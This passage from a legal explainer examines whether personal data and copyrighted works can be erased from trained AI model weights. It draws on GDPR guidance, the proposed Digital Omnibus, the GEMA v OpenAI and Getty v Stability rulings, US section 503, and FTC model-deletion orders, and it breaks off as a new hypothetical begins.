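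The guidance then acknowledges that developers generally cannot find a particular person in a model's weights today, and it lets them refuse a request if they demonstrate this. Grasshoff and colleagues call that a dangerous loophole if regulators read it broadly. Article 11 of the GDPR gives developers some support, since it does not oblige a controller to gather extra information just to identify someone. Searching a model for one person's data can also expose other people's. Some developers plant random test strings in the training data and check later whether the model repeats them, but this measures the model's general tendency to leak, not whether it would leak the engineer's name.

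The authorities and scholars differ most over retraining. The CNIL considers it so expensive that a developer "may in principle" reject the request. Juliussen, Rui and Johansen, whom Grasshoff and colleagues quote, argue that Article 17 entitles people to full retraining because it is the only method with a proven guarantee.

The wording of Article 17 favors Juliussen and his co-authors, because it has no exception for expense. But a regulator could hardly order a developer to repeat months of training because one memo mentions an engineer whose name nobody can extract from the model. The EDPB tells regulators to weigh the risk to the person, the volume of data and the technical and financial feasibility when choosing a corrective measure, and the CNIL applies similar reasoning to individual requests.

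Without retraining immediately, a developer can delete the engineer's data from its datasets now, train the next model from scratch without them, and retire the current model on its usual schedule. This does not help if the developer builds the next model by training the old weights further, so the engineer should ask which method it will use.

The EDPB suggests steps that work earlier. A developer could leave a reasonable time between collecting a dataset and training on it, so that people can object first. It could also offer an unconditional opt-out, accept erasure requests that meet none of the Article 17 grounds, and let people report prompts that bring up their data. The EDPB lists output filters and unlearning alongside these steps, as safeguards that help a developer justify the training. Listing filters as a safeguard is different from holding that a filter satisfies an erasure request.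 According to Grasshoff and colleagues, filters do not erase anything from the model, and under the CNIL's guidance they are a last resort when every other measure is disproportionate.

Regulators have stronger powers if the training itself was unlawful. They can order a developer to erase part or all of a dataset, or even the model, without anyone requesting it. But as of December 2026, no court or regulator appears to have ordered a developer to remove one named person's data from a language model's weights.

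### False statements and search results

Some people complain that a chatbot invented facts about them. In April 2024 noyb, a Vienna privacy group founded by the lawyer Max Schrems, complained to the Austrian regulator on behalf of a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT kept getting wrong. OpenAI said it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block everything else about the person. In March 2025 noyb filed a second complaint in Norway. ChatGPT had told a man that he was a convicted child murderer, and had mixed the invented crime with correct details about his home town and his children.

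Erasing documents would not have helped the Norwegian, because no document described the crime. The model had made up a plausible story. Under the Hamburg view, he could have demanded correction or erasure of the answer itself, but deleting one answer does not stop the model from giving it again. He needed the story suppressed in future answers, and perhaps a product that looks people up before it answers.

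European law has accepted suppression in place of erasure before. In 1998 a Spanish newspaper printed official notices about the auction of a man's property to pay his debts. More than a decade later, a Google search for his name still led to them. In *Google Spain* (2014), the EU's highest court held that Google had to remove the links from the results for his name, although the newspaper could leave the notices online, where people could still find them with other search terms. The court thought this was enough because the harm came largely from how a name search gathers scattered facts about a person.

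A filter on the engineer's name in a chatbot would work like delisting from a search engine, and it may be all she needs if she mainly fears that strangers will look her up. The comparison is imperfect because Google can remove one specific link from the results for one name, whereas a filter cannot single out the engineer so precisely. The Spanish notices also stayed with a newspaper that had its own right to publish them, while an AI developer holds the weights itself, and a filter does not change them. *Google Spain* therefore supports filters as a remedy for disclosure, but not as a form of erasure.

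### Who in the chain can act

The engineer also has to find the right company. Developers adapt and merge one another's models, and most know little about companies more than one step away. Grasshoff and colleagues call the derived models that nobody can trace "models in the dark". If the engineer gets a worrying answer from a customer service chatbot, the company named on it may not have written any of its training data or trained any of its weights.

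| Who receives the request | What they can do | What they cannot change |
|---|---|---|
| The source that first published the data | Take the page down, which keeps it out of later collections | Datasets and models that already include it |
| The developer that trained the model | Clean the dataset, retrain or try unlearning, and send new weights to the companies it supplied | Old copies that strangers downloaded |
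| A company that fine-tuned someone else's model | Clean its own training texts, change its own copy or switch to an updated model | The original model and others derived from it |
| A company that runs a model for users | Delete chats, filter answers and replace its copy of the weights | Copies on other companies' servers |
| A business that uses another company's chatbot | Delete its own records and pass the request on | Any weights |

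The developer that trained the model can do the most, but its legal duties depend on how it distributed the weights. If it kept them and sold only access, it has to update only one model. If it gave them to selected companies, Article 19 requires it to tell each of them about the erasure, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The CNIL also says it should send them a corrected version and, where necessary, require them by contract to use it.

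If the developer published the weights, Article 17(2) requires only reasonable steps to inform others, taking account of the available technology and the cost. That duty can amount to very little when, as with Meta's Llama models, people have downloaded the weights more than a billion times and the developer has no list of who still runs them. Grasshoff and colleagues suggest building an update mechanism into published models, as software companies do, but users could decline the update. The GDPR has no similar duty to pass on a correction to people who took data from a public source, so the Norwegian would be worse off than the engineer.

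Unlearning can itself leak information, because an attacker who can compare a model before and after the update may be able to work out what changed. Researchers have recovered deleted training data from simple models this way. The developer of a closed chatbot can withdraw the old version, but anyone who downloaded an open-weight model still has the old weights to compare with the new ones.

These problems grow when a developer keeps training the same weights, as Cursor does with its coding model. A valid request about one version would also apply to every later version.

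### The proposed change to the GDPR

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* (2026) explains that the Commission split the package into two tracks, one for the AI Act and one for the GDPR. The AI Act changes have been in force since July 2026, but the GDPR changes are still only a proposal. According to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that the European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, after which Parliament and the member states will negotiate with the Commission and any line may change. Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026) described the Parliament's political groups in early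 October as still far apart.

Three of the proposed changes affect weights. The Commission wanted the definition of personal data to state that information is not personal for an organisation that has no reasonable means of identifying the person. A developer could then have argued that its weights were not personal data in its own hands, even if a determined outsider could extract a name. In *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), the digital rights network EDRi welcomed the removal of this change from an early Council draft. The October position also keeps the existing definition, according to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*.

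**A legal basis for training.** The member states support a new Article 88bis, which would let developers process personal data for AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. Cornelißen notes that many developers already rely on legitimate interest, though the law has been in dispute. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the article "digital expropriation" and argues that it would assume a company's interest outweighs people's rights. The Council's February draft is less one-sided, because one of its introductory paragraphs would still require developers to meet every other condition for relying on legitimate interest.

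The article would make erasure harder to get. If training is lawful without consent, people have no consent to withdraw and will find it harder to argue that a developer processed their data unlawfully. They would mostly have to rely on the right to object, which noyb acknowledges the text still mentions. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticizes the Council from the other side, arguing that it is weakening the reform and leaving more to regulators whose strict readings made the reform necessary.

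The GDPR generally forbids organisations to process data about matters such as health, religion or sexual orientation. The Commission proposed an exception for AI, and the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), a working paper from February, sets out its wording. A developer would first have to take measures to avoid collecting such data. If it still found such data in a dataset or a model, it would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, it would have to protect the data effectively, and without undue delay, from being used to produce outputs or reaching third parties. The draft's example of disproportionate effort is removing memorized data when this would require re-engineering the model.

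Suppose the memo also mentions that the engineer was on sick leave when a colleague approved the faulty design. That is health data, so the developer would have to delete the sentence from its datasets. If the sentence had reached the weights, the developer could leave it there and block it from the model's answers.

The rule contradicts Hamburg's thesis, since a model that could not contain personal data would have none to remove. It would also make suppression an accepted substitute for removal under the GDPR. But the duty begins only when the developer identifies the data, and the CNIL accepts that developers can rarely find a person in a model's weights. A developer that doesn't look may therefore never have to act. The duty to protect the data "in any event" also has no obvious meaning for an open-weight model, which users can run without any filter.

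Oddly, the rule would cover health data but not the engineer's name or job title, which would remain under Article 17 with no exception for disproportionate effort. Developers will surely argue that if a filter is enough protection for health data, it is enough for a job title. The Commission did not propose to amend Article 17, so it is unclear whether a person could still demand full erasure of health data that the new rule lets a developer keep and block.

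Latvia also objected, in comments to the Council of the EU, that an exception for one technology undermines the GDPR's principle of treating all technologies alike. The member states revised the text in May and again before October, so the final wording may differ from the February draft.

### California's definition

Six weeks after the Hamburg paper appeared, Bloomberg Law's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach* (2024) reported that the paper had intensified an international debate. California soon took the opposite position with a law known as AB 1008, which its governor signed in September 2024. Since January 2025, the state's privacy act has stated that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including compressed files and AI systems capable of outputting personal information.

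This definition settles a question that European regulators decide case by case, but California's right to deletion is narrower than Article 17. It covers only information that a business collected from the person making the request, and the act excludes most information that is already public. An engineer in California would have a weak claim over the memo, because the chatbot provider got her details from the customer's lawyer.

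The law's wording also gives developers an argument for suppression. It refers to AI systems that can output personal information, and a system usually includes the filters around a model as well as the weights. A developer could claim that a chatbot with a reliable filter cannot output the engineer's name, and so does not contain it. That argument would fail for the weights alone if somebody ran them without the filter and got the name.

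## Does copyright law treat a trained model as a copy that can be recalled?

Copyright law may give the boiler company another way to reach the weights. The company or its law firm probably owns the copyright in the memo. A copyright owner can sue anyone who copies the work without permission, including a chatbot provider that had no part in the boiler lawsuit. Under section 503 of the US Copyright Act, a judge may impound infringing copies while the case is running and order them destroyed at the end.

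### What section 503 covers

The Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed by any method, and from which people can perceive or reproduce the work, directly or with a machine. A hard disk holding a pirated novel is a copy, although nobody can read it without a computer. If weights that can reproduce the novel also fit the definition, and the developer had no right to make them, a judge may order the developer to destroy them.

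Section 503 also covers plates, moulds, masters and other articles that people can use to make infringing copies. A publisher that proved only that a chatbot's answers infringed its copyright could argue that the model's weights are such an article, even if they are not copies themselves. The argument is stronger if the model recites the publisher's novel on request than if it once produced a paragraph of it, because most of the listed articles are masters of a particular work. A court would not order the destruction of a general-purpose machine such as a photocopier because somebody had copied a novel on it.

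The memo is a poor candidate for such a lawsuit. Copyright protects the lawyer's wording but not the estimate of the case's value or the engineer's name. The owner of a US work must also register it before suing, which means depositing a copy that the public can normally inspect, although the Copyright Office can make exceptions for confidential material. An owner who registers an unpublished work only after the infringement has begun cannot claim statutory damages, which are fixed sums, and has to prove its own loss or the infringer's profit. Songwriters, photographers, authors and newspapers have brought the relevant cases.

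### Song lyrics in OpenAI's models

GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. It won most of its case in a Munich regional court on 11 November 2025. The court held in *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (LG München I, 2025) that two models behind ChatGPT, 4 and 4o, contained reproductions of the lyrics.

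OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained on the lyrics. With web search switched off, GEMA's lawyers had asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were. The chatbot returned large parts of five songs. It gave less of the other four, including the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" and the first four lines of Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer", which total 15 words. It made up other verses.

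OpenAI replied that the lawyers had provoked these answers by repeating their prompts and by setting up custom chatbots described as experts who knew all lyrics. To show how far a user can steer a chatbot, it submitted a riddle of 13 questions whose combined answers formed lines from two of the songs. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA, whose own questions had contained little more than a song's title.

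They also ruled out chance, because the lyrics were too long and complex. That reasoning is weaker for "Männer" than for the longer texts, because 15 words is well short of the roughly 37 that researchers require, and four of the 15 are the song's title, which was in the prompt. Still, the lawyers asked for a particular song and got its opening lines in the right order, so chance is still a poor explanation.

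OpenAI's main legal argument was that nobody could identify any set of numbers in the weights that embodied a lyric, and that the probabilities of particular words arise only when a user enters a prompt. The judges relied on EU law, which protects authors against reproduction "in any manner or form". German courts accept any physical fixation that can make the work perceptible, even indirectly. An MP3 file is a reproduction even though it discards part of the recording, and some JPEG files spread the information about a picture throughout the file. The judges concluded that a lyric doesn't need its own place in the weights, and that they didn't have to decide how memorization works.

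The judges went further than their evidence when they wrote that the model had taken in the lyrics completely. For "36 Grad", the answer they relied on had the right chorus but an invented first verse. This did not change the result, because copyright also protects parts of a work.

German law lets people copy works for automated analysis, known as text and data mining. The judges accepted that this exception can cover the copies a developer makes while assembling a training dataset. They held that it did not cover the lyrics in the model's weights, because those copies serve no further analysis. They added that if developers cannot prevent memorization, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. OpenAI had told the court that current research offers no way to make a model unlearn a particular text.

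### What the Munich court ordered

The judges banned OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics in its language models and in its chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. OpenAI must also pay damages and tell GEMA how much it used the lyrics and what it earned from them.

GEMA did not ask the court to order the destruction of a model, although German copyright law allows claims for destruction and recall. The ban on reproducing the lyrics in models could have much the same effect within Germany. A filter would not satisfy the ban, so OpenAI would have to retrain the models, withdraw them or buy a licence. OpenAI asked for at least six months to adapt, but the judges refused because GEMA had sent a formal warning a year earlier and OpenAI had said that training a new model takes about six months.

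OpenAI had warned that it would have to stop its service in Germany, but it may have an easier way to comply. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* describes the order as covering the storage of lyrics on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI runs the models from several places in Europe, so it might be able to move them off German servers. The ban on the answers would still protect GEMA in Germany, but the weights would be unchanged.

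OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the Swiss law firm MME (2026), and Hogan Lovells lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Meanwhile, GEMA can enforce each ban by putting up €200,000 as security, but it would owe OpenAI compensation if the appeal court reversed the ruling. GEMA had asked the judges to refer the case to the EU's highest court, but they decided it themselves.

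The same chamber of the Munich court ruled against Suno, an American company whose AI generates songs, on 31 July 2026. It again treated memorization in the model as a reproduction, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). The judges also applied US law to Suno's training in the United States and found that it infringed copyright. Their order, LG München I (2026), bars Suno from copying the works in the United States to train a music model. Such a ban applies before the next training run, when leaving a song out still takes little effort.

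### Photographs and Stable Diffusion

A London judge reached the opposite result a week before the first Munich ruling. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, had sued Stability AI, which developed the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty alleged that Stability had taken millions of its photographs from the web for training. The model begins with random noise and removes it step by step until a picture matching the user's prompt appears.

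In the High Court's *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Mrs Justice Joanna Smith explains that Getty had dropped most of its case by the end of the trial. It gave up its claim over the model's training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom. It also gave up its claim over the model's outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that claim.

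Getty still argued that Stability had imported an infringing copy. UK law treats an article made abroad as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this test, even if they contained no photographs, because Stability had copied its photographs to make them. Getty expressly did not claim that the model was a copy of its photographs or stored any.

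Wilkins (2025) notes in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* that the judge agreed an article can be intangible. But the judge held that Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy, because it had never contained one. Simkins' *Secondary ruling in Getty’s UK showdown with Stability AI* (2025) summarises her finding that training on the photographs altered the weights, which learned patterns and features but never stored the photographs.

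Getty won nothing on copyright, only what Popple and Acton (2026) call limited and historic findings of trade mark infringement. But some of the judge's other findings would help Getty on appeal. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* reports that she considered downloading the weights in the UK to be importation, and thought that if the model had been an infringing copy, Stability would have known or had reason to know it.

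On 16 December 2025 the High Court let Getty appeal in *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, because reasonable lawyers could disagree about the meaning of "infringing copy" and no court had considered it for an AI model. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)* lists the appeal as pending. If Getty wins, weights trained abroad on unlicensed works could be infringing copies in the UK even if they have memorized nothing, which would go further than the Munich ruling.

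The conflict between the *Suno* judgment and the London one is less direct than The Freelance describes, because the two courts had different facts before them. The Munich judges had chats in which a model reproduced the songs, while in London Getty agreed that the model held no copies. That concession was about Getty's case and does not show that image models never memorize. In 2023 Carlini, Hayes and colleagues extracted about a hundred near-exact copies of training images from Stable Diffusion, mostly of pictures that appeared many times in the data.

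### Are memorized works copies in the weights?

The Munich judges cited *The Files are in the Computer*, in which the computer scientist A. Feder Cooper and the law professor James Grimmelmann argue that a model that has memorized a work is a copy of it under the US Copyright Act. They consider a work memorized if someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of it from the model. The Act's definition of a copy covers objects from which people can perceive or reproduce a work with the aid of a machine, so in their view a model can qualify even though people need software and a prompt to get the work out.

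Developers prefer to compare a model to a video recorder, which can copy any film but isn't a copy of one. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a recorder works equally well for every film, whereas a model can reproduce some works and not others. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, reproduced more of *Harry Potter* than of *Sandman Slim*. The software and the method of prompting were the same for both books, so the difference must come from the weights. On this view, the copy exists before any user asks for it. The argument applies only to works that a model has memorized.

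The best reply is that being able to produce a text is different from storing it. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on the Munich judgment, objects that the court relied on small fragments, and that memorization comes from representations spread across the model and mixed with its general ability to use language. It also cites Morris and colleagues' estimate of how little a model stores per weight, but that average is a poor guide to how much of a famous song a model stores.

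The point about general language ability is stronger. A model trained on German text with many rhymes needs less stored information to complete a chorus, and a long prompt reduces that need further. But GEMA's lawyers supplied only a title, and knowing German isn't enough to reproduce the lyrics of a particular song, so the information specific to that song must have come from the weights.

The reply is more persuasive when extraction is unlikely. If a model produces a passage once in a thousand attempts, it is hard to call the weights a copy of that passage, since the same weights produce something else the other 999 times. The Act doesn't specify how reliably a machine must reproduce the work. In a May 2025 report on training, the US Copyright Office took a middle position: weights can infringe if the model has retained a substantial amount of the protected expression in the work at issue.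 Under that approach, courts would have to decide work by work, using the kind of evidence an extraction expert can provide.

### What American plaintiffs have asked for and got

Section 503 applies only if the copying broke the law, and US law allows some copying without permission as fair use. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, in California, ruled on a lawsuit by authors against Anthropic. He assumed, as the authors claimed, that the models held compressed copies of their books, and still found the training to be fair use. The authors had not alleged that users received infringing passages. Under his ruling, section 503 would not have given the authors a right to have the weights destroyed, even if the weights were copies.

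Alsup treated the training datasets differently. He held that it was not fair use for Anthropic to download more than seven million pirated books and keep them as a permanent library. Facing a trial on damages for the library, Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement received final approval in July 2026.

The settlement agreement's recall remedy requires Anthropic to destroy the files it downloaded from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, and any copies derived from them, within 30 days of the final judgment. Anthropic may keep them longer if it has a legal duty to preserve evidence. The agreement does not require Anthropic to destroy, retrain or alter any model, and the company said it had not used the pirated files to build any model it had released. The authors gave up only claims over past conduct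 and kept any claims over what the models output. Of the five places, the recall reached only the training datasets.

Other fair-use rulings have left the question open. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta against Richard Kadrey and other authors. Experts could not get Llama to reproduce more than 50 words of any of the plaintiffs' books. But Chhabria thought that training without permission would often be unlawful if authors could show that it damaged the market for their work. In September 2026 the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected fair use for a legal search tool trained on Westlaw's case summaries. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Rio Times, 2026) reports that the court distinguished that tool from generative AI.

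*The New York Times* has made the broadest request. In its December 2023 complaint against OpenAI and Microsoft, it asked the court to order the destruction, under section 503, of all GPT and other language models and training sets "that incorporate Times Works", and to grant damages and a permanent ban on the infringement. To show that the models had memorized its journalism, the newspaper attached about a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had reproduced long passages of its articles. According to the Authors Alliance, the case was still pending in November 2026, so no judge has decided whether section 503 covers a commercial language model.

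The request is broader than the evidence. If "incorporate" means that the developer trained on the articles, the request covers nearly every model OpenAI has made, whether or not anyone can extract an article from it. If it means that a model's weights contain a substantial part of an article, the newspaper would have to show this for each model, including those released after it sued.

### Why calling the weights a copy doesn't settle the remedy

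If a judge decided that a model was an unlawfully made copy of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, destroying the copy would mean destroying everything else the model can do, because no one can cut the novel out of the weights. As plain text, the novel takes up about half a megabyte. That is about four millionths of the size of Llama 3.1 70B, whose weights take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. A pirated paperback doesn't raise this problem because it contains only the infringing copy.

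Under Section 503, a judge "may" order destruction "or other reasonable disposition", so the judge could instead make the developer pay, take a licence, block the passages or leave the novel out of the next model. A single songwriter would probably get one of these alternatives. A large group of owners would have a better case for destruction, because their works together account for more of what the model can reproduce, though the authors who sued Anthropic accepted money and the deletion of files.

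Under German copyright law, a court must refuse to order destruction or recall if it would be disproportionate. The Munich judges pointed out that the statute attaches this condition only to those claims, not to a ban on further infringement. They left open whether a broader principle might also limit a ban, but found no special hardship that would have justified limiting this one. GEMA may therefore have gained more by seeking a ban than it would have by demanding that the models be destroyed, because OpenAI could then have argued that nine lyrics were too small a part of the models to justify destroying them. The same argument failed against the ban, even though OpenAI said the ban would force it to close its German service.

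A court order to destroy published weights, such as Llama's, would not bind people who downloaded them but were not parties to the lawsuit. The copyright owner could sue those people separately, because copyright binds everyone, but would first have to find them.

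## When have authorities ordered a model deleted, and did it work?

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, has been ordering companies to destroy trained models since 2019. Christina Lee (2025), in *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, counts at least nine such settlements after the first order. European regulators can also order a developer to erase a model. *The New York Times* has asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models, but no judge has decided yet. Deleting a model avoids the difficulty of removing one document from its weights, because it destroys all the weights.

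The FTC's orders used to cover only data, not the algorithms trained on it. Weil's *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created from Unlawfully Acquired Data* gives the example of Google and YouTube, which the agency accused of breaking the rules on children's data but allowed to keep the algorithms they had trained on that data.

### The FTC's orders

Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, used data that an app had collected from Facebook users and their friends. The FTC's *Final Order* of November 2019 required the company to destroy the data and all work product derived wholly or partly from it, "including any algorithms or equations". The company also had to give the FTC a sworn list of everyone it had shared any of this with. A separate provision permanently barred it from using or benefiting from the information.

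By the time the FTC ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete its models, hardly anyone was left at the company to obey. It had filed for bankruptcy in 2018 and never answered the complaint, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Opinion and Order Against Cambridge Analytica*. The first model deletion order therefore came from a case in which nobody disputed the FTC's power to issue it.

Everalbum, which was still in business, ran Ever, an app that stored people's photos. The FTC alleged that the company had turned on face recognition for most users without asking and kept the photos of people who had closed their accounts. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, made public in January 2021, introduced the term "Affected Work Product" for any models or algorithms "developed in whole or in part" using biometric information from Ever's users. Everalbum had to destroy these, the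 photos from closed accounts, and the face embeddings (lists of numbers that software uses to compare faces) of users who had not agreed to them. Weil explains that the FTC could not seek a fine because this was the company's first offence, so losing the models was the part of the settlement most likely to hurt the company.

The next order may not have destroyed any model. In March 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, settled FTC claims that its Kurbo app had collected children's data without parental consent. It paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete any model built with the data. But Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) points out that the FTC had not alleged that WW trained any model on the data, and nobody had identified one to delete. The law firm took this as a sign that the FTC might put model deletion in settlements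 whether or not the case was about models.

Ring, which sells home security cameras, got easier terms in June 2023. Its employees and contractors had watched and labelled customers' videos for research. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023) covers only models that Ring had identified, or could reasonably identify, as products of that work. Ring could keep even those if deleting them was "technically infeasible", but its chief executive had to name each model and explain the reason under oath. The FTC's press release mentions neither limit and says Ring must delete any work products it had derived from the videos.

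Both limits have a weakness. A company with poor records can identify fewer models, so it has less to delete. And deleting a file is always feasible, so the exception makes sense only if "deletion" can also mean removing the videos' influence from a model the company wants to keep. On that reading, the harder it is to separate the data from the weights, the stronger Ring's case for keeping the model.

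In the Rite Aid case, the FTC objected to how the pharmacy chain had used face recognition in its shops. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) required Rite Aid to destroy the shoppers' images and everything derived from them, including models. But Rite Aid had obtained its system from another company, and Lee notes that the models built from the images may not include the one used in the shops. Deletion could therefore leave the model that caused the complaint untouched. The part of the order that protected shoppers was a use bar, a five-year ban on face recognition in Rite Aid's shops.

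The four orders whose texts set a deadline for destroying models differ in how they treat copies held by others:

| Order | Deadline for destroying models | Duties about other people's copies |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica, 2019 | 10 days after the order took effect | Give the FTC a sworn list of recipients |
| Everalbum, 2021 | 90 days | None in the deletion terms |
| Ring, 2023 | 90 days, unless infeasible | None in the deletion terms |
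| Rite Aid, 2024 | 45 days after the order took effect | Tell recipients, except government bodies, to delete, and pass their replies to the FTC |

Rite Aid's duty went furthest. It had to instruct recipients to delete and ask them for written confirmation, but they had not signed the settlement, and the order gave Rite Aid no way to make them comply. Rite Aid did not have to send the instruction to police forces that had received images.

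### How the companies showed compliance

Each order required the company to swear to the FTC, under penalty of perjury, that it had destroyed the models. The deletion terms do not require an outside expert to confirm this, though Ring's order does require independent assessors to review its privacy programme regularly. Everalbum's order also lets the FTC check compliance by demanding records, interviewing staff and posing as a customer. Everalbum's sworn statement is stronger evidence than one from the lawyer who uploaded the boiler memo would be, because Everalbum trained and stored its own models and could know where they were.

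The best public evidence of what happened next is the report that the company, by then renamed Paravision, had to file after a year. Paravision addressed deletion in one sentence, reporting that it had submitted its sworn statements on time. It added that the face-recognition technology it sold was not trained on data from the Ever app. It said its training images came from public datasets, employees who had consented, and suppliers outside the United States and Europe whose contracts required them to obtain consent. It also reported that its technology ranked among the best in the world in face-recognition tests.

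If the report is accurate, the order worked in that the company stopped selling models built on Ever users' photos. But Paravision kept much of the benefit, because the order didn't cover what its engineers had learned about building such models, and the company could keep competing at the top of its field using other pictures. The report doesn't make clear whether Paravision replaced its products because of the order or had already changed its training data. Ever had closed in September 2020, months before the settlement, so the company may have had time to prepare.

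### Orders that reach the company with the model

In January 2025, South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission found that Kakao Pay, a mobile payment service, had passed data on about 40 million users to Alipay without valid consent. Alipay had used the data to build a model that scored how likely customers were to have too little money in their accounts, and Apple used the scores in handling payments. The commission fined Kakao Pay and Apple, and ordered Alipay to destroy the model.

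Deletion suited that case because the model did one job and its data came from a known source, so destroying the model removed little that Alipay had obtained lawfully. Checking that the model was deleted is harder, because a regulator in Seoul probably has to rely largely on what a foreign company tells it about its servers.

In a similar American case a year later, the order did not bind the company that had the models. According to PPC Land's *OkCupid gave nearly 3 million user photos to a facial recognition startup* (2026), the FTC's complaint alleged that the dating site had shared the photos, along with location and demographic data, in violation of its own privacy policy. Clarifai received them in 2014. Bloomberg Government's *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection* (2026) reports that the settlement of 30 March 2026 forbids OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group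 Americas to misrepresent how they collect and disclose personal data. The settlement requires no payment and no deletion of data, according to Hughes and Whitford's *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026).

Clarifai said in April that it had deleted three million OkCupid user photos and the face-recognition models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026), although the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that the company certified the deletion to the FTC on 7 April, eight days after the settlement, and also told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress.

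Clarifai deleted the models without being ordered to, probably because of the publicity and the pressure from Congress, but only twelve years after the transfer. It kept whatever it had gained from the photos in that time, and a face-recognition model from 2014 would have been worth little by 2026.

On the day of the settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador told a privacy conference that people see data and algorithm deletion as "the more extreme measures". He did not rule them out, but said that a remedy "needs to actually solve the problem". Hughes and Whitford also point to a $10 million settlement with Disney over children's data that required no deletion. They contrast this with Lina Khan's time as FTC chair, when deletion was a common term in privacy settlements. Two settlements and one commissioner's remarks are weak evidence of a change in policy. But no U.S. statute requires model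 deletion, so it has depended on the FTC's willingness to ask for it.

Meador's test can fairly be applied to the earlier orders. Deleting Everalbum's models solved a problem, because the company had built a product from photos it had no permission to use that way. Rite Aid also had to delete any models it had derived from shoppers' images, but that did much less to address how it had treated those shoppers.

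### Does it matter how much the data contributed?

Tiffany Li, a law professor, made the case for model deletion in a 2022 article, *Algorithmic Destruction*. If a company has to delete only the data, it keeps the imprint that the data left on its model, which Li calls an "algorithmic shadow". She proposed that privacy laws include a right to have such models destroyed. A fine may not deter a company if the model is worth more than the fine, and the FTC could not seek one in Everalbum's case.

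Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, agrees that the remedy is useful but argues that the FTC's wording makes it far too blunt. He says the phrase "in whole or in part" creates a "no bad bytes" rule, under which a developer must destroy the whole model if one item in its training data is unlawful, whether or not the item made any difference. Suppose a developer unlawfully trained a model on the boiler company's memo, which accounts for about 1,000 of the 15 trillion tokens in the training data. Under the FTC's wording, the developer would have to destroy the model because of one part in 15 billion of that data.

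He also disputes the name "disgorgement". Disgorgement takes away only the gains that the wrong caused. If the memo added nothing to the model's value, taking the model away goes far beyond that. He thinks the FTC has used the remedy sensibly so far, in cases where it was plausibly proportionate, but doubts that everyone else will. A private plaintiff with a small claim could threaten a company's most valuable asset and force a large settlement. No court had ruled on the remedy when he wrote. Judges signed the orders against Ring and Rite Aid, but those companies had agreed to the terms.

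The strongest argument for the blunt rule is that it needs no measurement. Nobody can tell from the weights how much the memo contributed, and a developer facing a test of proportion would always say that the data in question hardly mattered. That would often be true of each person's data but not of all the data together. If a developer unlawfully took one page from each of a million people, the pages could have taught the model a great deal even though each one's contribution was negligible. A court could deal with this by judging the whole unlawful collection at once, which is easier in a case brought by a regulator or a class than in one person's lawsuit.

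Wilf-Townsend proposes that judges treat model deletion like other equitable remedies, which courts tailor to the circumstances. They would consider how culpable the defendant was, what it knew, who would be hurt by deleting or keeping the model, and whether a narrower remedy would be enough.

Lee objects that model deletion often misses its aim, and she divides it into two kinds by purpose. Data-based deletion destroys a model because the developer made it with unlawful data, on the principle that nobody should profit from a wrong. Use-based deletion destroys a model because it does harm, even if the developer made it lawfully, on the same logic as a product recall. She finds that both kinds often fail because many companies contribute to one AI system and many systems may depend on one model. Deletion may therefore harm companies that did nothing wrong while having little effect on the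 wrongdoer.

Lee also argues that if a company could have trained nearly the same model on lawful data, it saved only the cost of getting that data, and a court should take away that saving. Paravision's success with other images fits her argument. But the saving can be large, since Paravision had to buy pictures from suppliers who obtained consent.

### A small model and a large one

Suppose a start-up trains a face-recognition model on two million photos, including 1.5 million from an app whose users had not agreed to this. It sells the model to 40 shops.

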